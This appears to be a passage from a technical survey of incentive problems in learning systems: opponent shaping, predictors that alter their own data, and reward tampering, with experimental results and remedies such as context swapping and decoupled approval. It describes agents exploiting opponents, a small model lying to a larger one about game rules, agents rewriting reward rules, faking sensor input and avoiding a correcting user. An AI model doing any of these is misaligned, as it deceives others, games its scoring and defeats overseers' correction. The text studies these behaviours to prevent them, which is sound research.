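The naive learner saw the game's rules and the last round's moves. It updated after every 20-round episode to increase its payoff in that episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred since the start of the five-episode trial. It updated only at the end of the trial, to increase its total payoff. It could use the running count to observe indirectly how its opponent's play changed from one update to the next.

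Three of the games were at least partly competitive. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. In chicken, if only one player swerves, that player gets 1 and the one who goes straight gets 3, but both get −5 if neither swerves.

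The other two games tested cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, while two who both hunt hare get 1 each, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. The last game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6. After training, each pair played 100 games, with these average payoffs per round:

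| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

A payoff of 3.96 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma means that the shaper nearly always defected while its opponent nearly always cooperated. During training, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The result hardly changed when the opponent began with a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of cooperating. The final games show how the opponent played after training, but not whether it would have learned to defect if it had kept learning.

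The shaper had more information than its opponent, which alone might explain its success. To check, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. This made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the better-informed player earned 2.60 against 1.38, but when the researchers changed the words its opponent used for the two moves, it earned 1.00 against 3.00. Its earlier lead therefore came from how the models happened to play at the start.

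This check rules out extra information within an episode as the explanation. It does not separate the effects of the shaper's two other advantages, a memory and a score that both lasted across episodes. The researchers also tuned some of the shaper's training settings for each game and opponent, but kept the naive learner's settings the same in every game except matching pennies. They note that they tested only one small model, in games with two possible moves and no conversation.

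### What training finds without a shaping method

In all of these studies, researchers set out to produce shaping. LOLA's update includes a term for it. M-FOS and the language-model shaper have no such term, but their designers trained them on total reward across several of the opponent's updates. The results show that a learner can follow the incentive under these conditions, but not that ordinary training, which scores one episode at a time, would lead a system to steer its opponent's future learning. The naive learners in the same experiments were trained this way and mostly ended up defecting against each other.

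In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to act as a learning rule. After each match, the network uses a player's own experience to decide how to change that player's strategy. It was trained to achieve a high payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches and never saw the opponent's parameters or learning method. It still behaved in ways consistent with shaping, and it had the best average score in a tournament against established shaping methods.

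The researchers gave this rule no explicit instruction to shape its opponents, but its lifetime score covered the whole course of their learning, and 40% of the opponents it first trained on were naive learners. When the rule played against itself, the researchers scored both copies on their average payoff, so its cooperation with itself is weaker evidence about how self-interested learners behave.

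A player can learn to steer an opponent that adapts within an episode without any special training method. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) first trained a player against many random strategies, so it learned to identify its opponent and adapt during a game of 100 rounds. They then froze its parameters and trained a new player against it, using a standard reinforcement learning method and scoring one game at a time. The new player learned to exploit the way the frozen player adapted. It scored about 1.25 per round in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1.

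A model can also steer its rival through conversation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two models exchange messages and then divide some coins. Each model holds a rock, paper or scissors hand, and the coins are worth ten times as much to the model with the winning hand. The researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take more than its share. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins.

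The larger model's parameters never changed, so the small model influenced the larger one only through what it said during the game. Ordinary training can therefore teach a system to change an opponent's behavior even when the opponent doesn't learn between episodes.

### More than two players

Most shaping experiments have two players, and the shaper's advantage may not last in larger groups. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) placed one shaper among naive learners in four games with three to five players. They used Shaper, a simplified version of M-FOS that Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. The shaper exploited the others in every game with three players, but with more players its success varied, and the group's total payoff moved closer to what naive learners achieved without a shaper.

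The shaper had the most difficulty in games where cooperation is rewarded only if a majority cooperates. One plausible reason is that in a larger group, a single player's moves are a smaller part of what each opponent learns from, so the shaper has less influence through each opponent. But adding a player can also make cooperation easier to discover. One game required three cooperators whether it had four players or five, and players choosing at random would reach that number 31% of the time with four players and 50% of the time with five.

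Adding more shapers helped in some games but not in others. In a game where one person has to clear the snow for everyone, extra shapers raised the total payoff by making it easier to settle which naive learner would do it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. Above that share, it fell because the shapers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily.

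These results concern particular methods, so they do not set a general limit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method, Advantage Alignment, that can handle more than two players because it adds a term for each other player.

### When steering helps both players

The same shaping method can hurt or help the opponent, depending on the game. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues' shaper earned 4.63 per episode and its naive opponent −3.35, while pairs of naive learners scored within a point of zero. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players move around a grid to collect the means to cooperate or defect, the shaper earned 22.44 and its naive opponent 21.49, while pairs of naive learners earned about 5.6 to 7.0 each.

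Both games have the same causal path, from the shaper's play through the opponent's learning to the shaper's later payoff. A control incentive on the opponent is therefore not harmful in itself. To judge the harm, developers also need to know how the opponent's payoff changes, which the shaper's score leaves out. The players' combined payoff can also mislead. When M-FOS played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the combined payoff was −2.65, higher than the −3.96 for two naive learners, but the naive learner's own payoff fell.

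Mutual steering can also produce cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues let two players learn to extort naive learners, then trained them against each other. Each pressed the other to cooperate, and both became cooperators. Groups made up only of shapers (players that steer how others learn) from the start kept defecting. Groups that mixed shapers with naive learners reached cooperation, because the naive learners gave the shapers a reason to stop defecting. These results fall partly outside the single-agent theory, since neither shaper faces an opponent with a fixed learning rule.

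Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train language models to cooperate. The method rewards a model for helping the other player when the model's own recent results have been good, and for holding back when they have been bad. In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained this way averaged a reward of 2.96 per round, compared with 1.00 without the shaping term. A new model trained against one of them by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to cooperate, because it could not gain by exploiting its opponent. The method needs information about the other player's rewards during training. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

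Scoring each episode separately therefore removes the incentive to manipulate a rival's learning, but also the incentive to teach a rival that cooperation brings better results. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss is roughly the difference between −1.01 each for two copies of M-FOS and −1.98 each for two naive learners.

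## Data sources: predictors that change their own future data

A system's predictions can change the people or events it has to predict later. Suppose a news recommender is scored on how well it predicts which articles users will click. It can improve its score by learning more about its users, but the score also rises if users become easier to predict, either because their tastes narrow or because the unpredictable ones leave.

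Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues raised the problem of this second route at a workshop on safe machine learning, in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) later ran the first experiments to test which learning methods exploit it, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

Distributional shift is a change over time in the data that a system receives. It is auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. If a crash predictor learned from summer data, snow brings a distributional shift, but not an auto-induced one, because the predictor does not affect the weather. If the predictor warns drivers and they brake in time, its later data contain fewer crashes, and that shift is auto-induced. Auto-induced shift is not harmful in itself, since the warning is meant to reduce crashes.

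### Fixed data and live data

In ordinary supervised learning, developers collect a dataset before training a model on it. Every example already has its correct answer, and the model's predictions cannot change that answer or affect which example comes next. A causal influence diagram of this set-up has no arrow from the predictions to the data, so the model has no control incentive on the data.

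In online learning, the system keeps training on new data that arrive while people use it. The diagram now has arrows from today's predictions to the users, and from the users to tomorrow's data. As with an opponent that learns between games, the system can have an incentive to control the users' tastes only if its score also counts later results.

In practice, developers may train a system on today's error but judge it by its record over a month. Krueger and colleagues therefore have their own terms for the three questions about incentive, training and action:

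- It is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

"Present" is a looser term than the formal control incentive. An incentive is present if a behaviour would benefit the system, regardless of which variable the benefit comes through. An incentive can also be present but hidden. For example, a supervised learner would always score better on a test if it could memorise the answers, but developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

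In the news example, there is an incentive to drive some users away if they are harder to predict than the rest. This incentive is hidden from a learner that minimizes only its present error, because the benefit comes later. Even when the incentive is revealed, a learner may not act on it, perhaps because it can't predict which articles would make those users leave.

Good behaviour may therefore reflect only a lack of skill or data. To address this, Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests", tasks so simple that any learner should pursue an incentive that is revealed to it.

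### A small error now for easier data later

In the supervised learning test, the system predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. A always has a variance of 1. B normally has a variance of σ², but if the system predicts more than 0.5 for A, B's variance drops to zero at the next step.

The score is the squared error, and lower is better. For a number with average zero and variance *v*, predicting *p* gives an expected squared error of *v* + *p*². Predicting just above 0.5 for A therefore raises the expected error on A from 1 to about 1.25. B is then certain to be 0 at the next step, which lowers the expected error on B by σ². The total expected error over both steps is lower whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

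If σ² is 1, a system that always predicts 0 has a total expected error of 2 per step. A system that always predicts just above 0.5 for A has an error of about 2.25 on the first step and about 1.25 on every step after that.

Ordinary training does not lead to this trade. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each prediction in the direction that reduces the present error, and for A that direction is toward 0 on average. The reduction in error on B comes one step later, and the method does not take it into account when adjusting the earlier prediction.

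### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement learning test has the same structure but uses actions instead of predictions. An agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever it did on the previous one, but cooperating adds 1 to its next reward. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5.

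The best choice depends on how much the agent values the next step. If it multiplies the next reward by a discount factor γ, cooperating loses 0.5 now and gains γ, so cooperating is the better choice when γ is greater than 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which should make the agent ignore the next step and defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the agent is giving up present reward to improve its later situation, although its designers set it to count only present reward.

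### What an outer loop changes

Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the system). This method trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks them by their latest performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to every learner's settings.

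Population-based training is an outer loop, a process that selects or tunes learners by their results over many steps or episodes. It copies both a learner's parameters and its settings, so it selects for behaviour as well as for good learning rates. The learners inside the loop still train only on their current error or reward.

With the outer loop in place, learners often failed both tests, even though neither the scoring rule nor their own training method had changed. Failures were more common with short intervals, which gave the outer loop more chances to act. They were also more common in large populations, which were more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner for the outer loop to copy.

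Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. One is that the outer loop works on a longer time scale. If, at the end of an interval, one learner has been cooperating with its past self and another has been defecting, the cooperator earns 0 on the last step and the defector earns −0.5. The outer loop compares learners only by that last reward, which depends on the previous move, so it copies the cooperator. Meanwhile, the learners' own training pushes both toward defection at every step.

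To check this, the researchers replaced population-based training with a different outer loop, which adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over the interval. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, which a longer time scale can't explain. The other proposed mechanism is that past and present behaviour are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards.

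Krueger and colleagues give the example of five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. At the next step, the original defector earns −0.5 because its last move was a defection, while the copy earns 0.5. One step later, by the reward table, both defectors earn −0.5 and the three remaining cooperators earn 0. The outer loop then starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

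Correlation between successive moves can have this effect without any outer loop. The researchers tested Q-learning with no weight on future rewards and occasional random moves. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the learner's reward estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, so it would defect. In practice, most defections follow defections and earn −0.5, while most cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0, so the two estimates can stay almost equal. When the learner starts defecting, only the first defection earns 0.5, and the later ones pull the estimate for defecting back down.

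In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, it failed the test in ten, and the cooperation persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The researchers had started the learner with an artificial memory of earning −0.5 for defecting after a defection, and with cooperation as its previous move. Without a start of this kind, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but gives little evidence of how often it would arise by accident.

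The Q-learning result also shows a limit of the diagrams. The present reward depends on the previous move, which the present action can't change. A diagram of a single step therefore has no path from the action through the previous move to the reward, so it shows no incentive to control the previous move. The learner cooperates anyway, because its estimates don't separate what an action causes from what usually accompanies it.

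### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article in the top position, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article the user will click.

The users change according to two rules. Under the first, each type's loyalty to the service rises or falls with how much it likes the top article, and more loyal types visit more often. This changes who uses the service, which statisticians call covariate shift. Under the second, each type becomes more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top. This changes what a given type of user will click, which statisticians call concept shift.

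Each of 20 learners had its own copy of the service, and all the copies started with the same users. In one condition, the learners trained separately. In the other, population-based training ranked them by accuracy every ten steps and copied the best over the worst, without changing their settings. The researchers ran 20 trials, with the same random seeds in both conditions.

Population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the service.

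Some change was inevitable because the researchers built it into the simulation. A more accurate recommender should also cause more change, since it shows users their favourite topics more often and so strengthens those preferences. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the two conditions at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training caused more shift than separate training only above 60% accuracy, and below that it caused less. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

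This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the unit tests. In those tests, a learner that pursues the incentive visibly gives up some of its present score. In the news service, the recommendation that best predicts today's click may also narrow the user's tastes the most, so the learner may not have to give up any score. Comparing at equal accuracy doesn't fully solve this, because narrower tastes make the predictions more accurate. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings. It held when the user types began about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

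### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and at every step each learner moves to the next copy. If a learner improves its environment, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit.

In the prisoner's dilemma test, for example, a cooperating learner still gives up 0.5, but the extra 1 goes to a competitor. The cooperator therefore looks worse, and the competitor better, when the outer loop next compares them. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

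Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every run, context swapping also stopped the Q-learner from settling into cooperation.

In the news service, however, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift caused by population-based training, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies had become too different. They all began with the same users, but those users changed in different ways, so a good recommendation in one copy could be a poor one in another.

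Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) analyse this failure in causal terms in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. In their view, swapping approximates scoring the learner on how the environment would have developed without its present influence. But learners eventually return to earlier copies, every 20 steps if there are 20 copies, and can then benefit from changes they made there, so swapping weakens the control incentive without removing it. The copies also drift apart, so the next copy no longer shows what would have happened in the one the learner just left. This drift matters little when only the last move counts, but much more when effects build up over hundreds of steps.

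Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation with 100 random seeds while testing a changed objective of their own. Context swapping slowed learning at first, so the users' preferences drifted less. Later, constantly changing the users made the recommenders more accurate, apparently by preventing them from fitting too closely to one group. Preferences then drifted further than they did without swapping.

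Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because these simulated users always come to like what they see. Changing the incentives could not remove this drift, since showing people any articles causes it. Developers who want to prevent it would have to change what the system can show or how people respond.

Context swapping also assumes that the copies do not affect one another, but in a real service, users in different groups talk to each other and share articles. A learner's influence on one group could therefore reach the group it serves next.

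### Feedback without steering

Many systems retrain on data they have influenced. This creates a feedback loop, but the system may have no incentive to steer it. The theory of performative prediction, which studies predictions that affect what they predict, formalizes this distinction.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, compare two standards for a model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on its own resulting data than this model does on the data it produces. Only the second standard counts a model's influence on the data as part of its performance.

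An example from earlier work shows how far apart the two can be. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1 and is scored by its squared error. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is 0.5 or less, and 0 if it is higher. A model that predicts 0 produces an outcome of 1, so its developers retrain it to predict 1. That produces an outcome of 0, so they retrain it to predict 0 again. The error is 1 every time. Predicting 0.5 would give an error of only 0.25, but retraining never settles there, because that prediction produces an outcome of 1 and the developers would then retrain the model to predict 1.

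This example has no single stable model. Farina and Perdomo prove that a broad class of learning methods, including gradient descent under suitable conditions, still reaches a weaker form of stability. If one picks at random among the models that the method produced along the way, no fixed alternative would do much better on the data those models generated. The theorem does not guarantee that the method finds the model with the most favourable influence. This fits the unit tests, where ordinary learners reached the answer that was best for their current data rather than the better one that required changing the data.

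Predictions that affect their own future data can also settle at a stable value. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose that actual watch time is 10% due to the video's quality and 90% due to the prediction. If quality alone corresponds to 10 minutes and the first prediction is 30, the next is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, and the one after that is 26.2. The gap shrinks by a tenth each time, so the predictions settle at 10. If the prediction's weight exceeded 1, the predictions would grow without limit unless the developers added a large enough penalty on high predictions.

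Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train on a mixture of human text and their own output. If 90% of each new training set is the model's own output, the model's distance from the human text still shrinks by a tenth per round. With no new human text, the distance doesn't shrink. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training. With finite samples, models can come to misrepresent the text they started from. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) study how the properties of the training data affect that shift.

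Recent experiments on deployed systems and language models have found feedback, but they don't test whether a learner gives up present performance to get easier data later. The clearest field evidence comes from a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026). Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities encouraged users to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the promotion ended.

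Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content and learned from their response to the campaign to show them more. The temporary change in recommendations altered the data, which then altered later recommendations. A control incentive would need both of these causal links. But the platform's staff chose to promote the videos, so the experiment does not show the recommender influencing users in order to improve its later score. The explanation also doesn't require the users' tastes to have changed, only that the recommender learned about tastes they already had.

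The worry with chatbots is that a model learns its users' opinions and then repeats them back with added authority. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 users who consulted an adviser that could see everyone's beliefs. The users' opinions converged toward one end of the range on all four topics tested. A language model played every role and was not trained during the simulation, so the adviser could not have learned to make its users more predictable.

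Qiu and colleagues also analysed a year of real conversations with GPT models. After some version changes, the range of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to narrow faster. But over the whole period, the range narrowed among GPT-4 users and widened among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage because other changes over time could have caused the pattern.

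Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to population-based training in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They gave a small language model 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains, kept only the solutions that worked, and trained the next version on them. After five rounds, the model solved 196% more problems in two domains and 401% more in the third. They prove that this process is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each accepted solution and 0 for the rest, although nobody explicitly specified that reward.

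Corrêa and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen when users decide which outputs to share online and developers train the next model on them. The users' choices would then act as a reward that nobody designed. If a model's outputs could also change what users are willing to share, they could affect the success of later versions. This could not happen in the planning experiment, because a computer program checked the solutions and the model could not change what the program accepted.

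## Evaluators: agents that can alter their own scoring

In the planning experiment, the model could not reach the program that checked its solutions. A system that can reach its checker may be able to raise its score without doing the task any better. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering and distinguishes two forms, in which the agent changes either the rule that computes its reward or the information that the rule receives.

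Take a self-driving car that earns a reward for arriving at its destination. If it rewrites the program that computes the reward, it has changed the rule. If it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived, the program still works as written but receives false information. Each form has its own causal path, and so does honest driving:

- changing the rule: action → reward rule → reward
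- changing the input: action → sensors → observation → reward
- doing the task: action → position of the car → observation → reward

All three paths run from the decision to the score, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the rule and the sensors as well as on the car's position. Exploiting a badly written rule, as in much specification gaming, is a separate problem because it doesn't change the rule or the sensors.

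An agent restricted to the ordinary moves of its task can sometimes still alter its scoring rule. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate rule changes with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At every step it receives

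reward = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *r* × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so *d* should be 1 and *r* should be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with the opposite values. The grid has a square for each stored value, and stepping on it flips that value between 1 and −1. Another square stands for the user, and stepping there sets both values correctly. With one diamond and one rock available, the reward per step is:

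| Rule | Diamond only | Rock only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule (*d* = −1, *r* = 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Intended rule (*d* = 1, *r* = −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Altered rule (*d* = 1, *r* = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that only maximises reward does best by setting both values to 1 and pushing everything into the goal area. That earns 2 per step, while the other two rules allow at most 1. It then has to avoid the user, because a correction would set *r* back to −1.

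Suppose the agent moves the same two objects, but the rule is what it would have been if the agent had never stepped on the square for *d*. In this nested counterfactual, the reward is 0 instead of 2, which confirms that there is a control incentive on the rule.

The grid alone doesn't show that these moves are tampering, since the same layout could represent a game whose goal is to flip switches. Developers therefore have to state the conditions under which they trust the rule. Here, they trust it as long as the agent doesn't step on the stored values and doesn't walk around the user. The second condition matters because an agent can keep a faulty rule in place by avoiding whoever would correct it.

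### Judging plans by the present rule

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward rule. He had the agent evaluate its plans with its current rule. The agent adds up the rewards that this rule would give to future states, whereas a standard agent adds up the rewards that whatever rule is in place at the time will give. Everitt and colleagues call Schmidhuber's approach current-RF (reward function) optimization.

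The design removes the arrow from the later rule to the later reward. In the grid, setting *d* to 1 no longer helps, because the agent judges the result with *d* still at −1. The agent also can't change the present rule, which is already in place when it acts.

The agent still has a reason to influence its scoring rule, because the later rule determines what it will do later. Under the starting rule, a rock in the goal area earns 1 per step. If the user corrects the rule, the agent will later take the rock out and bring in a diamond, which the starting rule counts as −1. An agent that foresees this will avoid the user and go on gathering rocks. Omohundro had predicted in general terms that agents would protect their goals from change.

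A second version of the design removes this path too. The agent plans as if it would follow its present rule for the rest of the episode, even though its later actions will follow whatever rule it has by then. In its calculation, the later rule has no effect on the later actions, so it gains nothing by influencing the rule. In the grid, it heads straight for the rocks, which takes it across the user's square. The user corrects the rule, and the agent gathers diamonds instead.

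This agent accepts corrections, but it has no reason to seek them and no longer has a reason to protect a good rule from accidents. If the user stood in a far corner of the grid, the agent would carry on with the rocks. It may also waste effort, for example by moving rocks into the goal area that it later has to move out. Everitt and colleagues leave developers to decide between the two versions, based on whether protection from accidents matters more to them than the ability to change the rule.

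Both versions require that the rule affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read the rule, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. In both versions, the rule must also score the state of the world regardless of which rule is stored at the time. The version that foresees its later behaviour also requires that the rule carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the rule to learn from the user's reaction.

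### Learning a rule that the agent cannot shift

Another approach treats the intended rule as a fixed but unknown fact, and the user's corrections as evidence about it. The agent's reward depends on what the user actually wants, which the agent can't change. The agent's actions can affect the evidence, but the evidence doesn't directly affect the reward, so the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative.

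Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want the intended rule or the starting rule, and believes that a correction is right 90% of the time. Before it visits the user, a diamond in the goal area has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. After a correction in favour of diamonds, the value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The agent should therefore visit the user at once. It gains nothing by stepping on the stored values, because it knows that it caused the change itself and that the new values are not evidence of what the user wants.

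Unlike the agents that judge plans by their present rule, this one has a reason to seek corrections and can plan for them in advance. But its designers have to supply the 90% figure, because the agent never observes the intended rule and so can't learn from experience how reliable corrections are. If the designers had set the figure at 50%, the value of a diamond would stay at 0 after any correction, and the agent would ignore the user. The agent can also go too far in seeking better evidence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user.

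A variant avoids the need to specify how reliable corrections are. The agent predicts which rule the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there, and then maximises reward under that rule. Its real actions do not affect this hypothetical rule. To predict the rule, the agent must learn how users change rules, and the same causes must operate in the real and hypothetical cases. However, the agent may disregard a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical case, such as one prompted by a mistake the agent has since made.

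Both kinds of learning can take a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining them with the agent that accepts changes to its rule, so that the agent also accepts changes to the learning process. A user who saw the learning go wrong could then switch it off, and the agent would have no incentive to prevent this.

### Rewarding beliefs instead of sensor readings

These designs protect the rule but not its input. In a second grid, the agent sees only four nearby squares, and the rule counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a particular square adds a fake diamond to the view, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

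This blinds the agent, which deters it somewhat if it needs to see to earn more reward. The deterrent disappears if the rule uses a separate camera, since the agent can then falsify that camera's input and still see clearly.

A rule based on the full record of actions and observations could in principle solve the problem. In this grid, it could give a reward only if the agent moves up once, moves right once and stops, which is the best way to deliver the diamond. But anyone able to write such a rule could have programmed the route directly, so this proves little more than that a solution exists.

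In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that remembers taping a picture to its lens should still believe that the goal area is empty, and so earn nothing for the picture. Under this design, the reward no longer depends directly on the agent's observations.

Observations still affect beliefs, so a path remains from the sensors through the beliefs to the reward, and the arrow test alone can't show that the design is safe. Its safety depends on whether the agent's model of the world is good enough to discount false readings. There is reason to expect this in the grid, because the agent's first view is accurate and a fifth fake removes all the others. A model trained to predict future observations therefore does better if it keeps track of the real diamonds. The agent can't form reliable beliefs about whether a task is done if its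 observations never reveal this.

The rule must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent's model represents 90% confidence that the diamond is in place as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the rule uses the first number. If further training reverses the order, the same confidence becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the rule rewards the opposite result. An agent that foresees such a change has an incentive to preserve its model, possibly by resisting further training. If the agent instead plans as if its model will never change, it has neither that incentive nor any reason to protect the model from damage.

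### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Everitt and colleagues reasoned about ideal agents and did not train any. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea on neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account. The agent therefore only has to maximise the immediate approval for each action. *MONA* later tested a similar restriction on agents that could block a camera or write their own tests.

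Approval alone doesn't stop tampering. Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the number the agent receives. The agent receives 1 for honest work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

Decoupled approval breaks this connection by drawing two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer. If the policy tampers half the time, the extra 10 appears in half of the answers, whichever action the agent asked about. The average answer is then 1 + 5 = 6 for honest work and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering, so work keeps the advantage of 1 that it would have without tampering.

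The proof assumes that tampering raises the answers to all questions equally, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An action might instead raise approval only for questions about that same action. In the example, if the policy tampers with probability *p*, questions about tampering would then get 10*p* on average, which is more than honest work gets once *p* exceeds 0.1. Tampering would therefore spread only if it started above that rate. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their method could tolerate such actions if they were rare enough, but left the proof to later work.

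Tampering still raises the recorded score, so the protection comes from how training assigns credit. Under the original assumption, a policy that always tampers gets an average recorded score of 10, while one that always works gets 1. An outer loop that ranked whole learners by recorded approval would therefore copy the one that tampers. For the same reason, a diagram that treats the choice of policy as the decision still has a path through tampering to the score, while a diagram of the question alone does not. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about analysing objectives in isolation. They describe two versions of their Q-learning method that receive identical feedback. Only one version corrects for how often it asks about each action, and the other converges on tampering in some settings.

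The 2020 experiments took place in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples for reward. Pairs of blocks stored the feedback as the distance between them, so an agent that pushed a block changed its own feedback. An episode counted as tampering if the true and recorded values ever differed by more than 10. In the main task, the results after training were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
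|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, direct policy updates | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, direct policy updates | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

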